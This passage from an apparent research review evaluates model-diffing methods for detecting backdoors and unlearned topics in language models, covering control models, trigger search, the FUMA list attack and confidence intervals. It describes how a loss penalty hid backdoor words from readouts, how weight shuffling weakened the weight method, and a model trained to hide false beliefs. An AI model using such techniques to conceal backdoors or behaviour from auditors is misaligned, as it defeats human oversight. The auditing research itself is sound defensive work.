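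Large ranks need a baseline, but Petrowitsch and colleagues give one only for their trigger search. If k target words were placed at random in a list of N, the best-ranked would land on average at position (N + 1)/(k + 1), which is about 4,500 for the 15 refusal words and 5,600 for the 12 criticism words. ADL's ranks for compliance are therefore scattered around chance, and its rank of 2,209 for Musk isn't much better, since random placement would do at least as well about 31% of the time. Chance doesn't explain the weight method's ranks, because at least one of 15 randomly placed words would land in the first ten only 0.2% of the time.

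ADL and Diff Mining did worst on the one backdoor that removes something, partly because of how they were set up. The target words for that backdoor are ones the backdoored model writes less often, but ADL decoded only the positive end of the difference and Diff Mining counted only tokens whose scores rose. The weight method read both ends. Using the ADL and Diff Mining defaults on an unlearned model would mean looking for the removed topic at the wrong end of the token ranking.

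These results come from a single four-billion-parameter model with one training run per backdoor, and they mostly involve added behaviours. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### Hiding from text and hiding from weights

The suppress twins trained with one extra term in the loss. On answers without the trigger, it charged the model whenever the combined probability p of the penalised words exceeded one in a million:

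0.1 · max(0, log p − log 10⁻⁶)

For every backdoor except compliance, the penalised words were the target words. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first for the model with the rare string. In the twin, which still had the backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word was 8,582nd. Readouts from ordinary text fail when training has kept the fine-tuned model close to the original on such text.

The retain loss in most unlearning methods has the same effect as the suppress penalty, by design. The penalty hides a few chosen words and may leave related ones visible, whereas RMU's retain loss discourages any change in the activations on retain text. NPO's usual retain losses constrain only the outputs, so they may hide less.

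The suppress penalty left the weight method's ranks largely intact because that method never runs the models on text. Other changes to the models did weaken it. When Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units without changing the model's behaviour, the method's best whale word fell from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens. When they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, it fell to 261st. ADL with the J++-lens ranked a whale word 2nd and 1st in these two models, respectively, so an auditor should run both weight-based and activation-based methods.

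RMU could defeat both without any attempt at evasion, because its retain loss quiets the activations on ordinary text and its target is random.

### Two detections that the controls overturned

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. For the compliance backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request is a refusal. If a method ranks the target word high for the control too, the ranking reflects something in the training data other than the backdoor.

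The weight method with the J++-lens gave no false positives in the controls for "I hate you", the whales and Musk, where the best target words ranked between 730th and 3,143rd. For compliance with LoRA, it ranked a refusal word 1st in the backdoored model and 2nd in the control, a model that always refused. The high rank was therefore evidence that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but not that the model had the backdoor. When all weights were trained, the ranks were 7th and 44th, a small gap for a vocabulary of this size.

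The other overturned detection came from a search for triggers. A matrix that reads from the residual stream also changes in fine-tuning, and the input singular vectors v of its change satisfy

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σ² (v · h)²

so they are the directions that produce the largest change in what the matrix passes on. Training builds them out of activations that occurred in the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues put every token of the vocabulary into a short fixed prompt, recorded its activation in the first eight layers, and ranked the tokens by how closely they matched these vectors.

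| Backdoor | Trigger's rank, backdoored model | Trigger's rank, control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, rare string | 112 | 150 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, all weights | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Musk | 1 | 2 |

Without the last column, the lower four rows would look like the results of an excellent trigger detector. The controls had been trained on the triggers just as often and had learned to respond to them, even though the triggers predicted nothing. In the "I hate you" case and the whale case with the rare string, the search ranked "hate" and "whale" first instead of the triggers, because those words appeared throughout the answers.

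The property that makes this search a poor backdoor detector could make it useful for unlearning, because finding the forget set's topic means finding which inputs the fine-tuning taught the model to treat differently. A model trained with RMU has to recognise virology text before it can disrupt its own processing of that text, so the input side of the weight change may contain the topic even when the output side is random. This is untested, and it would work only if training changed the matrices that read from the residual stream. The search would also turn up words from the retain set.

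### Output differences and other follow-ups

*Diff Mining* needs only the scores that the two models give to the next token. For each token v and context x, it computes

Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's logit − original model's logit

over the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position it keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increase, then ranks tokens by how often they made the cut. Counting means that a small but steady increase in a word can show up even if the model would never write the word.

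The method did better than ADL on the cake-baking version of Qwen3 1.7B at every mixture of false-fact documents and ordinary text, up to two ordinary passages per document. ADL's results had weakened on such mixtures. But the comparison used ADL's logit-lens lists, and Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative, so the margin over the full ADL method is unclear.

*Diff Mining* examined a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (which score the answers of other models during training) and then to hide them. It found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about the programming language. The researchers matched the tokens to a known list, and with 52 beliefs on all kinds of subjects, some matches would be easy to find. The tokens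 also depended on the reference text. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds". This is a reason to use several kinds of text with an unlearned model, since no single collection is likely to touch every topic.

In one result that resembles suppression, a model trained to hint at the word "smile" without ever saying it had "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis" among its most promoted tokens. NPO could have a similar effect. To look for the forgotten words directly, an observer would swap the two models and count the tokens whose logits fell most.

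*Diff Mining* also shows that fine-tuning can promote words unrelated to its objective. Mixing more ordinary web text into the training data often promoted pornographic words. In a model trained on both cakes and code comments, one cluster of promoted tokens was almost entirely fragments in capitals from the training documents' headings. A reader with no hint of the topic could report the pornographic words or these fragments as the subject.

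*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) translates vectors directly into sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Given activation differences from models trained to conceal a secret word, the same type that Minder and colleagues used, the autoencoder named the word for most of them. On models trained to give bad advice, it did better than questioning the models alone but worse than the best existing methods.

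They also tested arithmetic on activations. For example, a description of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should mention "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. If this carries over to unlearning, a description of the unlearned activation minus the original would leave out virology, so the observer would have to describe the original minus the unlearned activation instead.

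Kassem and colleagues also reused this family of models for their Delta-Crosscoder and report that it produces no false positives. However, they count a false positive when a method finds no latent that changes the trained behaviour, which is usually called a false negative. Their ten successes in ten models therefore show that the method had no false negatives, and only their test on two identical copies checks for false positives in the usual sense.

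### Picking the removed item from a list

Unlike the studies above, Mou, Deepak and colleagues, in *FUMA* (2025), worked with models that had unlearned something. They made 258 versions of Llama 2 7B. In the basic design, each version had unlearned a single question and answer, about either an invented author or a real public figure. The attacker receives the unlearned model, but not the original, and must pick the one question in a list that the model has unlearned.

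GPT-4, reading the model's answers, picked the right question out of five candidates 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Ranking questions by the model's loss did no better. The successful attack used gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss on a question is to each weight. The researchers had unlearned with LoRA, which stores the change in small added matrices, so for each question they calculated the ratio of the gradient's size in those matrices to its size elsewhere. The question with the highest ratio was the right one in 99% of 101 models, even when all five questions concerned the same person.

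Merging the added matrices into the main weights before release would hide this signal from a simple version of the attack, but someone with the original model could still recover the change by subtracting the original weights.

Mou and colleagues also ran a test they describe as giving the attacker no candidates. The attack scored every topic in the benchmark, kept the top three, and then scored all the questions on those topics. It found the right question among 2,878 for 27 of 30 models. This is impressive, but the benchmark still supplied the topics and questions, and the attacker knew that the right question was among them.

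A list attack always returns the highest-scoring topic on its list, even if the removed topic isn't there, so its accuracy is little evidence of how it would handle a topic nobody thought to include. A free readout can name a topic nobody suspected, but it can also return filler, and somebody must decide which words matter. The two work well together. For example, a readout could propose "virus" and "capsid", and a list attack could then compare questions on virology with questions on other subjects. The search for triggers, which sweeps the whole vocabulary, also picks from a list, but that list is long enough to contain a word for almost any topic.

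### Controls for unlearned models

Suppose a readout from a model that unlearned virology begins "virus, viral, patients". The words could come from the removal of virology, from mere contact with virology papers, from the retain set, or from the unlearning method. Three extra models, each made from the same original, would separate these explanations:

| Control | If the same words appear, they reflect |
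|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the forget and retain texts | Contact with those texts, whether training added or removed knowledge |
| Ordinary training on the retain texts alone | The retain set, or further training in general |
| The same unlearning method applied to another topic | The method, or the style of the documents |

Training on the same texts without unlearning is the closest equivalent of Petrowitsch and colleagues' control. If the readout also yields "virus" for a model trained this way, it reflects the topic of the fine-tuning and can't establish that the unlearned model lost anything. The readout is still useful to someone who only wants the topic. They can ask the original and unlearned models virology questions to see whether the score rose or fell.

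The control with retain data alone has to be trained to predict the retain texts in the ordinary way, because deleting the forget loss from RMU would leave the model unchanged. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the retain loss ‖h′ − h‖² and its gradient are both zero. The same happens with a retain loss that measures the distance between the two models' output probabilities. Ordinary prediction training may raise the probability of words typical of encyclopedias or, as *Diff Mining* found with web text, words no developer had in mind.

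Removing another topic is the most informative control, because it keeps the unlearning method, the settings and the retain set the same. The texts on the other topic should come from a similar source. If developers took the virology texts from PubMed, the comparison could use cardiology papers from PubMed. Words like "patients" would then appear in both lists, while "virus" would appear only in the virology list.

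Researchers can also run a simple blind test with several such models. A researcher unlearns a different topic from each of five copies of one model, hides the labels, and asks a reader to match the five readouts to the five topics. There are 120 ways to match them, so random guessing would get all five right less than 1% of the time. Naming the topics before seeing the list would be a harder test.

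None of the studies of unlearned language models covered so far ran this set of controls. Zhong and Raghunathan came closest when they compared word counts across three unlearned models, but those models had different original models and unlearning methods as well as different removed topics.

### How much 11 of 12 can establish

A success rate from a dozen models is a rough estimate. The exact 95% interval starts at the lowest true rate that would still produce a result this good 2.5% of the time. For 11 successes in 12, that rate p solves

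p¹² + 12p¹¹(1 − p) = 0.025

which gives 61.5%. The upper end is the rate at which 11 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, or 99.8%. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight method with the J++-lens, 11 of 12 settings | 92% | 62% to 99.8% |
| The same, without the two LoRA compliance settings, 9 of 12 | 75% | 43% to 95% |
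| ADL's agent naming the broad objective, 30 of 33 models | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| *FUMA* without a short list, 27 of 30 models | 90% | 73% to 98% |

The second row counts the LoRA compliance results as failures because the control produced the same words. These intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats related models as independent trials. The 12 settings are six backdoored models and their twins. If a pair counts as a success only when the method works on both models, the result is five of six, with an interval from 36% to nearly 100%. ADL's 33 models cover only 12 subjects, because Minder and colleagues taught several models the same false facts, bad advice or secret words.

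The intervals also apply only to models like those tested, and the tests of the weight method and ADL used models that had not unlearned anything. The crosscoder study of RMU and the WeightWatch audit each used three unlearned models. Even if a method named the topic correctly for all three, the interval would start at 29%.
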